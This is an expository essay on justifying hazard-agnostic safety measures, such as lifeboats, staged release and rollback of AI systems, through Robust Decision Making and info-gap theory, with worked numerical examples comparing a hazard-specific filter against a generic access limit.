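# Robust decision-making and info-gap theory as justification for hazard-agnostic safety measures

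## What is a hazard-agnostic safety measure, and why is it hard to justify?

A hazard-agnostic, or generic, safety measure limits the damage whatever goes wrong, rather than guarding against one particular danger. Lifeboats, for example, can save passengers after a collision, a fire, or an accident of a kind that no naval architect had imagined. Similarly, operators of AI systems can limit who may use a system and what it can reach, release it in stages, or shut it down. The usual argument for these measures is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, but the ordinary way of deciding which safety measures are worthwhile begins with such a list.

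Two methods from decision analysis, Robust Decision Making and info-gap theory, seem to offer a way to justify hazard-agnostic safety measures. Analysts who use Robust Decision Making compare options across a large set of simulated futures, and those who use info-gap theory ask how wrong a best estimate can be before an option stops being acceptable. Both methods favour options that hold up over a wide range of conditions, which is roughly what people claim generic safety measures do. Whether the methods justify such measures depends on what happens, in each method, to the hazards that the analyst left out.

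### Hazards, risks and safety cases

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. The IEC, an international standards body for electrical technology, defines it as a "potential source of harm" and includes electric shock, fire and drowning hazards among its examples. The OECD's definition of an AI hazard, reproduced on the website beSpacific, covers any event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident.

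Risk differs from hazard because it includes how likely the harm is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with the ocean. It is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on a large liner, because the liner is a safeguard. They also count awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who does not. They recall a man in Los Angeles who, unaware of a rattlesnake in his mailbox, would have said there was no risk in putting his hand in. An organisation is in the same position when it faces an unlisted hazard, one absent from the analysis on which its decision or safety argument rests.

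Safety arguments often take the form of a safety case, which a British defence standard defines as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment (quoted in ASEMS, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report*, 2024). The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety policies. Analysts identify hazards near the start of the work, before anyone assesses or reduces a risk, so any hazard they miss is also missing from the argument.

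### Specific and generic measures

A hazard-specific measure is designed to address a single identified hazard. Using fireproof material in place of flammable material is one example. A vaccine is another, because it protects against a particular disease, whereas hand-washing gives some protection against many infections, including some that no doctor has yet described. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses vaccines, masks and hand-washing to show how imperfect defences add up, but these examples also show how defences differ in breadth.

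Engineering has many generic safety measures, and *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes several. A dead man's handle stops a train when the driver falls asleep, and would also stop it if he fainted or left the cab. Nuclear reactors can shut down automatically in critical situations. Sweden's proposed store for nuclear waste has a chain of barriers, with the waste in a copper canister, the canister in bentonite clay, and the clay in deep rock. If the canister fails for a reason that nobody included in the calculations, the clay may still hold the radioactive material.

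*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys both hazard-specific and generic measures for AI systems, though it groups them by the level at which they act rather than by breadth. The specific measures include training-data filters, which developers use to try to keep a model from learning how to assist in a chemical attack, for example, and classifiers that flag requests belonging to a known class of misuse. Restricted access, gradual release and rollback to an earlier version are generic. An operator can roll a system back without knowing why it misbehaves, if someone notices the misbehavior in time.

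Many safety measures fall somewhere between specific and generic. One example is the safety factor, the margin by which a structure is stronger than its expected load requires. Hansson notes that an engineer typically chooses a safety factor with one failure mechanism in view, such as fatigue or plastic deformation. Yet according to standard accounts of structural mechanics, the margin should compensate for five things: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of the failure mechanism, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. A beam with spare strength can carry an unexpected load whatever its origin, but it gives no protection against a toxic leak. A generic measure is therefore generic only over some range of causes, and anyone who defends one has to say roughly what that range is. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson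 (2008) collected 24 safety principles from the engineering literature and found that important aspects of them make better sense when risks with known probabilities are distinguished from other kinds of uncertainty.

### What the standard calculation leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick reduce risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a list of scenarios, each with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. To get a single number, an analyst multiplies each probability by its damage and adds up the results:

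expected loss = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ

Kaplan and Garrick themselves dislike the single number because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance, and they prefer to keep the whole curve of damages and probabilities. For generic measures, the list of hazards is a problem even before the sum is taken. A measure's benefit in this calculation is the amount by which it lowers the sum. A hazard that is not among the *n* entries adds nothing to the sum with or without the measure, so protection against it has zero calculated benefit, while the measure's cost counts in full. A generic measure's effect on the listed hazards does count as a benefit, but measures designed specifically for those hazards will usually score better.

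Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who comes up with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would save more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the outcome would then be disastrous. (The builders of the *Titanic* trusted a hull with sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and provided lifeboats for about half the people on board.) Most readers will agree with him about lifeboats, but he offers no way to tell how much to spend for this reason, since the calculation may be wrong whether the ship has one set of lifeboats or two.

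Kaplan and Garrick had answered the general complaint when it was made against the Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of the risks of nuclear power. In their paraphrase, the critic worried only about the scenarios that the analysts had not thought of, so no analysis would ever satisfy him. They give two answers. The first is that any alternative to building reactors would also need a risk analysis, which would be incomplete too, so incompleteness by itself is not a reason to reject one particular option. The second is to add an "other" category to the list for every scenario not otherwise included. The analyst then has to assign this category a probability, and has at least one piece of evidence, which is that no such scenario has happened yet.

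The point about incompleteness correctly shows that an incomplete list of hazards is not enough reason to decide against building. It does not show that two options are equally exposed to the omitted hazards, and advocates of a generic measure claim that their exposure differs. Adding an "other" category improves the analysis by including omitted hazards in the sum. A record without surprises helps estimate how probable such hazards are, but it provides very little evidence of how bad they would be or how much a given measure would reduce the risk from them. Both of those quantities must be estimated from other evidence before the generic measure is credited with any benefit.

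There is good reason to think the omitted part is large in AI safety. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a hazard-analysis technique from systems engineering, found no systematic method for identifying hazards in the safety frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had in 2025. The frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 0% for identifying unknown risks because its framework mentioned no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment. Published catalogues of AI risks help only partly because they can give a misleading sense of completeness, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Databases of past incidents are also limited because they depend on voluntary reports. Feakins and colleagues say it is currently unclear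 which hazardous events a developer should identify.

Few AI developers compute a sum like the one above. According to Ziosi and colleagues, they mostly judge each risk separately, against thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, and combine the risks only implicitly or not at all. A generic measure is still hard to justify under this approach, because thresholds also exist only for dangers that somebody has named. Ziosi and colleagues therefore warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

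### Three kinds of ignorance

"We do not know what will happen" can describe quite different situations, and a method that works in one may be useless in another.

Sometimes an analyst trusts a model but is unsure of a quantity in it. For example, an engineer may know how a beam bends but not exactly how strong a particular batch of steel is. Measurements help, but less so with extreme values. Hansson points out that test data on materials are often not enough to distinguish between two standard probability distributions that are similar in the middle but differ greatly in the tails, where structures fail.

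In other cases, people can list the possibilities but have no probabilities for them, or disagree about the probabilities. For example, drivers with better brakes may drive as before, or they may drive faster and brake later, as some are known to have done. Hansson argues that no meaningful probability can be assigned to either reaction before the new brakes are on the road. The textbook term for this in decision theory is "strict uncertainty". Sniedovich (2007) explains in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that the term still assumes the decision-maker knows the state of the world will belong to a given set, but has no idea which state in that set will occur.

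That exception doesn't apply either when nobody has listed the possibility. For example, a structure might fail through a mechanism that no theory describes, or users might put an AI system to a purpose its developers never considered. Generic measures are hard to justify in such cases, which are also where people most want them. Philosophers and economists study this problem as "unawareness".

The term "deep uncertainty", common in policy analysis, can apply on either side of these distinctions. It means that the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values to use. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) describes conditions in which both experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised". A surprise may be an extreme value of a familiar quantity or an event nobody had considered, and a method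 that works for the first may not work for the second.

### Four rules for choosing

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing between options whose results depend on unknown facts. Four of them recur throughout the debate about robustness.

Someone who maximises expected value needs a probability for each possible result of an option. They multiply each result by its probability, add the products and choose the option with the highest total (or, for losses, the lowest).

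Laplace's principle of insufficient reason sets the probabilities by assumption. A decision-maker who has no reason to think one state of the world more likely than another treats them all as equally likely and compares each option's average outcome.

Abraham Wald's maximin rule requires no probabilities. The decision-maker looks at the worst result each option could produce and picks the option whose worst result is best. If *f*(*d*, *s*) is the reward from decision *d* in state *s*, she chooses the *d* that maximises the minimum of *f*(*d*, *s*) over *s*.

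Minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, is also a worst-case rule. It selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's result in a given future and the best result available in that future.

Sniedovich uses a small puzzle to show how far such rules can diverge. A stranger called Joe leaves four envelopes on a doorstep. The finder may open one and keep the money, and the others then self-destruct. Each envelope has a list of amounts in Australian dollars printed on it, and Joe promises that the true amount is one of them. The table shows his lists and the averages and regrets calculated from them. The regrets assume that every combination of contents is possible.

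| Envelope | Possible amounts | Smallest amount | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 10; 20; 300; 786 | 10 | 279 | 499,999,990 |
| E2 | 2; 102,349; 4,000,000; 56,435,432; 99,999,999; 500,000,000 | 2 | 110,089,630.33 | 784 |
| E3 | 201; 202 | 201 | 201.50 | 499,999,799 |
| E4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 499,999,800 |

Someone using Wald's rule opens E3 and is sure of at least 201 dollars. Someone using Laplace's rule, or minimising the largest regret, opens E2, which averages about 110 million dollars. Expected value cannot be calculated without probabilities. Sniedovich criticises Wald's rule as extremely conservative and says it can lead to very expensive protection. He also points out that Laplace's rule cannot be applied where no uniform distribution exists, for instance when the unknown could be any real number.

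The average for E2 in the table differs from Sniedovich's printed figure of 1,336,745.33. His statement of the puzzle lists six amounts for E2, but he averaged only the three in his table of results (2, 4,000,000 and 10,234). Laplace's rule chooses E2 either way, so Sniedovich's argument survives. Still, the change in the list moved the envelope's value by a factor of about 82, and the rule provides no way to detect a missing amount. Wald's figure for E2 stayed at 2 only because the smallest amount happened to be on both lists. Minimax regret is just as vulnerable, since the regrets are calculated from the same entries. All of these rules rely on Joe's promise that the true amount is one of the printed figures, and there is no such guarantee with an unlisted hazard.

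### A running example

A small numerical example will help to compare the methods. Its numbers are invented, and they describe no real system. The operator of an AI service can afford one safety measure. Measure S is a filter against one listed hazard. Measure G is a generic limit on what the system can reach. Write *v* for the loss from the listed hazard and *u* for the loss from all other hazards, as they would be with neither measure in place. Each measure costs 1 to run. S removes nine-tenths of *v* and leaves *u* alone, whereas G halves both:

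total loss under S = 1 + 0.1*v* + *u*

total loss under G = 1 + 0.5*v* + 0.5*u*

The operator's best estimates are *v* = 10 and *u* = 2. At those values the loss is 4 under S and 7 under G, so an operator who relies on best estimates buys the filter. The standard calculation, strictly applied, counts only the listed hazard, which makes the losses 2 and 6 and increases the filter's advantage. With *v* at 10, G becomes the better choice once *u* exceeds 8, four times its estimate.

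Suppose next that she trusts her estimate of *v* and admits one other possible value of *u*, namely 10.

| Measure | Loss if *u* = 2 | Loss if *u* = 10 | Average loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| G | 7 | 11 | 9 | 11 | 3 |

Laplace's rule and minimax regret lead her to S, and Wald's rule leads her to G. If she minimises expected loss, she should choose G only if she thinks the higher value is more than three times as likely as the lower. If she had written 20 instead of 10, all three rules that need no probabilities would have led her to G.

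So her decision depends heavily on the second value she chooses, and she has no reason to choose 10 rather than 20 for a hazard that nobody has thought of. The example also makes her task easier by combining everything off the list into a single quantity *u* and assuming that G halves it. For a hazard that really is unlisted, she would have to justify that assumption.

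## How does Robust Decision Making compare options, and is its preference for robustness rational?

An analyst using Robust Decision Making (RDM) would advise the operator in the running example to try many combinations of *v* and *u* rather than settle on a single guess about *u*, the loss from hazards not on her list. The operator would work out the loss under each measure in every combination and look for a measure that does acceptably well in most of them.

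### Origins and purpose

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed RDM at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, around the turn of the millennium. In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of the method, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) trace it to two older planning techniques. In scenario planning, a group writes detailed stories about two or three possible futures and plans for each. In assumption-based planning, the group looks for assumptions that, if false, would make the plan fail. Lempert and his colleagues added computer simulation, which lets analysts test a plan in thousands of futures instead of two or three.

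One motive was distrust of forecasts. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte et al., 2014), a World Bank paper that Lempert co-wrote, describes a yearly survey in which American economists forecast the next year's growth and give a range they are 90% sure of. Between 1993 and 2010, actual growth fell outside the range in six of the eighteen years, when about two would be expected.

The other motive was to deal with disagreement. In a conventional analysis, the parties have to agree on assumptions before anyone compares the options, and they may never reach that agreement. Kalra and colleagues propose instead that analysts first test the options under everybody's assumptions, and that the parties then try to agree only on what to do. For example, two officials choosing between mobile and central clinics for vaccinating children may disagree about where people will live but still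 find that the same kind of clinic is cheaper under both forecasts.

### The steps of an analysis

The people involved first list the options, say what result they want, and name the facts they are unsure about. Analysts then build a computer model that calculates the result of any option, given values for those facts. They choose a plausible range for each uncertain fact and have the computer draw many combinations of values from the ranges. Each combination is one future, and together they form the ensemble of futures.

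Next, the analysts run every option through every future and score the results. They can set a requirement, a level of performance that counts as good enough, and record whether each option meets it. Or they can calculate each option's regret in each future and check whether it is small. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defined a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the RDM literature on how small regret must be, and presume that decision-makers set their own threshold. Either way, the preferred option is the one that is good enough over the widest range of futures, a preference known as robust satisficing.

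The analysts also look for what an option's failures have in common. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives a simple example based on Boston's water supply. The analysts required a 95% chance of meeting full demand in any given year, and worked backwards to find the changes in rainfall and temperature at which the existing reservoirs would fall short. The participants then knew which conditions a better plan would have to cope with. In a full RDM study, people use such findings to design new options, often ones that change course when a warning sign appears, and the analysts repeat the exercise with those options included.

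### Scenario discovery

In the Boston example, only two quantities were uncertain, and a straight line on a graph separated success from failure. With sixteen uncertain quantities, the failures may lie in scattered pockets that nobody could find by looking. RDM analysts then use a technique called scenario discovery. An algorithm searches the simulated futures for simple regions, usually boxes with upper and lower limits on a few of the quantities, that contain many of an option's failures and few of its successes. Two ratios describe how well the boxes do this:

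coverage = failures inside the boxes ÷ all failures

density = failures inside a box ÷ all futures inside that box

High coverage means the boxes miss few failures, and high density means few of the cases inside them are successes. Analysts also want the boxes to be few and simple enough to understand. These aims conflict because drawing a bigger box usually raises coverage but also takes in more successes.

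Helgeson describes how David Groves and Lempert applied the method to water supply in southern California. They considered 24 strategies and ran a model of urban water demand, with 16 uncertain inputs, at 500 points. Their base case was the strategy that looked best on the state water department's projections, and they counted it as failing wherever another strategy beat it on cost by more than a set amount. Scenario discovery produced two boxes, defined by only three of the 16 inputs. In the box labelled "Rapid Growth", the base case left the region short of water, and in "Soft Landing" it paid for supplies that nobody needed. Failures made up 61% and 63% of the points in the two boxes, which together covered 75% of all failures.

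So the base case did well enough in 39% of the simulated futures inside the Rapid Growth box, and a quarter of its failures lay outside both boxes. Helgeson explains that analysts accept this loss of accuracy to give decision-makers a picture they can understand. The ratios are also estimates from a small sample. Trying every combination of just two values for each of sixteen inputs would take 65,536 runs, and Groves and Lempert had 500. That may be enough to find the main weaknesses of a water plan, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the plan has no others.

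### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000) compared three policies for reducing carbon dioxide emissions: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission energy technology, and the two combined. Lempert still uses this example to teach the method, in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) and *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025).

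All three policies could adapt to events. The tax began at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5% a year, but returned to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy began at 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended once the technology had half the market, or after 15 years if the technology had less than a fifth.

The model simulates a population of producers, each of which chooses between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. Producers differ in their preferences and their caution, and they learn from one another how well a new technology works. The technology may also become cheaper as more of them adopt it. The model has more than 40 parameters, and for many of them Robalino and Lempert had no good evidence for estimating probabilities. They used a search algorithm to find combinations of values consistent with what they did know.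 The model had to reproduce the market shares and emissions of 1995, and no new technology could go from 1% to 50% of the market in under 20 years. The search produced 1,611 acceptable combinations.

Robalino and Lempert then used a statistical analysis of the 1,611 combinations to find which parameters most influenced the market share of low-emission technology in 2045. They varied four of these, along with the severity of climate damage, and held the rest at their averages. The four were the fall in cost as use grows, the amount that producers learn from each other, their aversion to risk, and the differences between their preferences. They scored each policy by its regret, measured in the present value of world output from 1995 to 2045.

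The tax alone did best when producers were much alike, learned little from each other, and gained little from falling costs. The combined policy did best when producers had varied preferences and could either learn a lot from each other or gain a lot from falling costs. Then a subsidy brings in the producers most willing to try the new technology, and the others benefit from their experience. Robalino and Lempert found no case in which the subsidy alone was a viable response to climate change.

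Robalino and Lempert asked how likely the favourable conditions would have to be before a policymaker should prefer the combined policy, rather than declaring it the winner by counting futures. The answer was odds of about 1 to 2, or a probability of roughly one third. This threshold is useful because people who disagree about the probability may still agree that it is above one third. But to calculate the odds, Robalino and Lempert had to weight the futures within each group, and they weighted them equally. For example, they divided the probability of a world with substantial learning and falling costs evenly among five levels of those effects.

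Finally, they searched roughly 5,000 points from the full range of parameters for counterexamples, and found some cases that favoured the tax alone: where producers did not learn from each other, where they learned little and had identical preferences, and where energy costs had no effect on economic growth. This genuine attempt to break the conclusion is a strength of the method, but it could only find counterexamples within one model. In earlier work, Robalino and Lempert had made climate damage depend on current emissions rather than on the carbon dioxide accumulated in the atmosphere, and the combined policy had done relatively worse, which no number of runs with the later model would have revealed.

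### The running example over an ensemble

The operator can do a small version of the same analysis by hand. As before, the loss is 1 + 0.1*v* + *u* under S, the filter, and 1 + 0.5*v* + 0.5*u* under G, the generic limit. She now requires the loss to be at most 12. The table shows the loss under S, followed by the loss under G, for three values of *v* and five of *u*.

| | *u* = 0 | *u* = 2 | *u* = 8 | *u* = 12 | *u* = 20 |
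|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 5 | 1.5 / 3.5 | 3.5 / 4.5 | 9.5 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 9.5 | 21.5 / 13.5 |
| *v* = 10 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 7 | 10 / 10 | 14 / 12 | 22 / 16 |
| *v* = 20 | 3 / 11 | 5 / 12 | 11 / 15 | 15 / 17 | 23 / 21 |

Suppose her analyst tests *u* at 0, 2, 8 and 20. With three values of *v*, this makes twelve futures. S meets the requirement in 9 of them and G in 8, so she buys the filter. If a second analyst tests *u* at 2, 8, 12 and 20 instead, G meets the requirement in 7 of the twelve futures and S in 6, so she buys the generic limit. Neither analyst has made a mistake, and both have covered small, medium and large values of *u*.

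The reversal occurs because the first analyst left out the column where *u* is 12, which contains the only two futures in which G meets the requirement and S does not. S meets it and G does not in only one future, where *v* is 20 and *u* is 8. When *u* is 20, both measures fail, so the count treats them as equal, although the loss is smaller under G by between 2 and 8. Ignoring that difference is awkward in a method for judging measures that are meant to limit harm.

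Scoring by regret does not remove the problem. If the operator counts a regret of 3 or less as small, S has small regret in more futures than G in the first ensemble (10 to 8), but G has small regret in more futures than S in the second (10 to 9).

Filling in the ranges evenly, instead of using so few values, wouldn't solve her problem, because the result would still depend on where the ranges end. With *v* anywhere from 5 to 20 and *u* anywhere from 0 to 20, S meets the requirement over 48.75% of the area and G over 47.5%. If the upper limit on *v* is lowered to 15, G meets it over 60% and S over 50%. More computing power would give more accurate percentages, but she would still have to choose the limits.

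### Does counting futures assign them probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad think it is too early to defend RDM by its results rather than with a theory of rational choice, because the method is young and its users make policies whose effects will take decades to appear. Lempert himself, in 2019, listed more extensive evaluation of the method's effectiveness among the work still to do. Evidence that forecasts often fail does not help much either, since it supports every alternative to forecasting equally. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore ask whether robust satisficing makes sense in principle.

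A policy that is best according to someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous according to other probabilities that fit the evidence just as well. Ignoring those other probabilities seems unwise, but it is hard to say how much weight to give them. A permissive rule would allow any policy that is best on at least one acceptable set of probabilities, and would probably allow all three carbon policies. A strict rule would require a policy to be best on every acceptable set, and would presumably allow none of them. Rules based only on the worst case, or on the worst and best cases, ignore all the others. Robust satisficing avoids these extremes by judging a policy on whether it does well on *most* of the possibilities, which requires a way of measuring how many possibilities there are.

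Their first challenge is that this measure looks much like a probability. S met the requirement in 9 of the first 12 futures. If all 12 are equally likely, S has a 75% chance of success, and ranking the measures by their counts gives the same order as ranking them by this chance. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted this equivalence in 1972 for a similar measure of robustness. Counting acceptable outcomes gives the same answer as Laplace's rule if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0.

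In the running example, *u* is above 8 in a quarter of the futures in the first ensemble and in half of those in the second. An operator who compares options by counting futures gives each future equal weight, so she acts as though the chance of a large unlisted loss were 25% under the first ensemble and 50% under the second. Yet she turned to RDM because she had no basis for giving that chance a number.

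Advocates of RDM can reply that they need not count futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes allow for a version in which the ensemble consists of probability distributions, and an option is robust if its expected result is acceptable on a wide range of them. Lempert has said that a rule of this kind, the domain criterion that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, inspired RDM's preference for robustness. Someone using Starr's rule gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities and chooses the option that is best on the largest share of them.

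In the simplest version of the operator's problem, *v* is 10 and *u* is either 2 or 10. If *p* is the probability that *u* is 10, the expected loss is 4 + 8*p* under S and 7 + 4*p* under G. S is therefore better whenever *p* is below 0.75. That is three-quarters of the range from 0 to 1, so Starr's rule selects S.

Moving up a level does not obviously get rid of the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad recall an objection from Leonard Savage, the statistician who proposed minimax regret. Someone who is unsure which probability is correct, and spreads her confidence evenly over every value of *p*, should be 50% confident that *u* is 10, because the average value of *p* is 50%. This is an ordinary probability, and she could use it to minimise her expected loss. In this example, that would mean following Laplace's rule.

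One reply to Savage's objection is that the share of probability distributions favouring an option need not be a probability. Probabilities apply to a sample space, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is realised, like the six faces of a die. Some philosophers hold that a set of probability distributions need not be a sample space. If the evidence is too thin to support any precise probability, then the reasonable state of mind is the whole set, and no single member is the correct one. The share of the set that favours an option is then like a committee vote, where 60% support for a proposal does not mean it has a 60% chance of being right.

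Mogensen and Thorstad offer this reply themselves, but are not sure how many people it will persuade. Writers on deep uncertainty often say that the probabilities are "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists but nobody knows which it is. If so, the set of distributions is a sample space after all.

The reply does not work when the ensemble consists of states of the world, as it does in most RDM studies. Exactly one state of the world is the true one, so the operator's *v* and *u* will have only one pair of values. The possible pairs therefore form a sample space, and equal weights on them behave just like equal probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the charge that RDM tacitly uses probabilities harder to answer here, and the reversal between the two ensembles suggests that they are right.

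The charge is less serious for an analyst who uses the ensemble as Robalino and Lempert did, to find out which probabilities matter. In the second ensemble, G is more likely than S to meet the requirement if the two futures in which only G succeeds are together more probable than the one in which only S succeeds. The operator still has to judge whether they are, but that is a narrow judgement of probability that doesn't depend on the number of futures in the table, and other people can see and dispute it.

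### Why settle for good enough?

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge concerns satisficing, which means accepting a result that is good enough. A decision rule can favour robust options without satisficing. Starr's rule, for example, counts the cases in which an option is *best*, whereas RDM analysts count those in which it is acceptable.

RDM's developers often cite Herbert Simon, who described satisficing as a way of searching. For example, someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a certain price because waiting for more offers is costly. Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that this justifies RDM's rule. Participants in an RDM study do search for new options, but the rule itself compares options that have already been found, and looking at one more of these takes no extra effort. Mogensen and Thorstad think the rule is closer to the view of the philosopher Michael Slote,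 who argued that it can be rational to choose a satisfactory result even when a better one is available. Slote imagined a dying man in a fairy tale who is granted a wish and asks for his family to be comfortably off, although he could have made them richer and would prefer that.

Slote's view has the unwelcome consequence of allowing someone to choose an option that is worse than another in every future, and RDM's rule may share it. Suppose a second supplier offers the operator the same filter at a running cost of 2 instead of 1. Its loss is higher by 1 in every future, but in the first ensemble it still meets the requirement in the same 9 futures as S. A rule that counts only successes rates the two filters equally, so it allows her to buy the second one.

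A straightforward solution to this problem, suggested by Mogensen and Thorstad, is to treat robust satisficing as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a rational choice. The operator would first discard any measure that isn't acceptable over a wide enough range of futures, and then choose among the rest on other grounds, such as rejecting any option that is worse than another in every future. She could also consider how bad the failures are, which would give G some credit for the smaller losses when *u* is 20. The drawback is that robustness no longer decides between measures if more than one passes the first stage.

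They then draw on voting theory for a positive reason to count acceptable results rather than best ones. If each probability distribution is a voter, Starr's rule is plurality voting, in which everyone votes for one favourite. Robust satisficing is approval voting, in which everyone votes for as many candidates as they find acceptable.

The two methods can disagree. When *u* was either 2 or 10, S was preferred on three-quarters of the probability assignments. But if the operator accepts any measure with an expected loss of at most 10.5, S is acceptable for every *p* up to 0.8125 and G for every *p* up to 0.875, so G is preferred. If she lowers the limit to 9, S is preferred again. Whoever sets the limit therefore has considerable influence over the result.

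The argument for approval voting is that it avoids vote-splitting. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60% of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. Under plurality voting, the mix wins. But if someone divides the mix into two versions, one with a larger subsidy, its supporters may split evenly, leaving each version with 30% and letting the tax win with 40%. Approval voting avoids this problem because most people who approve of one mix would approve of the other. Vote-splitting matters even more for decisions than for elections, because there is no natural way to count options, and anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

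This advantage depends on a fixed standard of approval, but RDM's developers usually score options by regret, which depends on what other options are available. In the second ensemble of the running example, G had small regret (3 or less) in 10 futures and S in 9. Adding a third option, shutting the service down at a loss of 12.8 in every future, lowers the best available loss in some futures and so increases the regret of G and S there. S then has small regret in 8 futures, and G and the shutdown in 7 each, so adding an option that nobody would choose has changed the winner from G to S. Under the fixed requirement of 12, the shutdown fails in every future and G still beats S by 7 futures to 6.

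Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want to avoid strategies that look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more that irrelevant options don't affect the choice. They also note that if a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, the regret would be zero, even though the outcome would be a catastrophe. For dangers on this scale, they recommend a threshold that doesn't depend on the available actions.

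Their argument gives someone who wants a robust option a good reason to prefer a fixed requirement over both Starr's rule and regret. It gives weaker support to the claim that robust satisficing is the right rule overall, as they admit at the end of the paper. Approval voting may be better than plurality voting but worse than methods that need no threshold of acceptability. They regard this as the main obstacle to justifying the combination of robustness and satisficing, and they reach no firm verdict.

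### Framing a decision or settling it

These criticisms assume that RDM is a rule for choosing, but Helgeson argues that methods of this kind contribute more to the earlier stage of setting up the decision. Decision theorists usually begin with a completed table of options (rows), possible states of the world (columns) and results (cells), then argue about how to choose a row. RDM analysts put most of their effort into deciding what the rows and columns should be. Helgeson suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in this work, and observes that decision theorists say little about where options come from.

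Lempert's own descriptions of the method mostly agree. In a 2006 paper that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, he and his colleagues wrote that RDM "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision-makers to consider. His 2025 chapter on climate decisions, which RAND posted in February 2026, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. It makes the computer analysis part of a process of "deliberation with analysis", in which the parties learn and try to reach a consensus. In other recent work on deep uncertainty, he stresses using several models instead of one and warns that analyses based on prediction can undermine public trust.

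If RDM only frames decisions, the first challenge loses much of its force, since a count of futures doesn't have to settle the choice. But framing a decision also influences it. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the designers of any decision tool need some idea of what makes a decision good in order to tell which information to emphasise. The operator who sees only the first ensemble never sees a future in which G succeeds and S fails, so she could deliberate carefully and still have no reason to buy G.

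Helgeson identifies similar effects in scenario discovery. The boxes describe where one favoured option fails, which makes it harder to compare the alternatives fairly. Analysts can partly correct for this by repeating the exercise with a different option as the base case. The boxes also depend on the ranges, which experts set by judgement. A quantity with a wider range tends to explain more of the failures, and so is more likely to appear in the boxes.

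RAND lists water resources, energy and coastal resilience among the areas in which it uses RDM. Experts in these fields disagree about the future, but they can start from records of rainfall, energy use and storm damage when they set the ranges. The operator has no such record for *u*, the losses from everything she has not listed. She can use RDM to find that, with *v* at 10, only the generic limit meets the requirement when *u* is above 10 but no higher than 12. She would need other evidence to judge whether *u* is likely to fall in that range, or whether it could reach 20, where both measures fail.

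## How does info-gap theory measure robustness?

With info-gap theory, the operator would start from her best estimate of *u*, the loss from hazards not on her list, which is 2. She would then work out how wrong that estimate could be before the loss under each measure became unacceptable. The measure that tolerates the larger error is the more robust one. When she used an ensemble of futures, her choice depended on where the range of *u* ended. An info-gap analysis doesn't require her to set a maximum for *u*, but she does need an estimate to start from and a limit on the loss she will accept.

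### Origins in mechanical engineering

*Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) defines an "info-gap" as the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to make a reliable decision. Yakov Ben-Haim, of the mechanical engineering faculty at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory. According to the Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?*, the theory grew out of work on the assay of material (measuring how much of a substance a sample contains), then on mechanical systems, and later on their reliability. Ben-Haim published a book on reliability in 1996 and a general theory of decisions in 2001.

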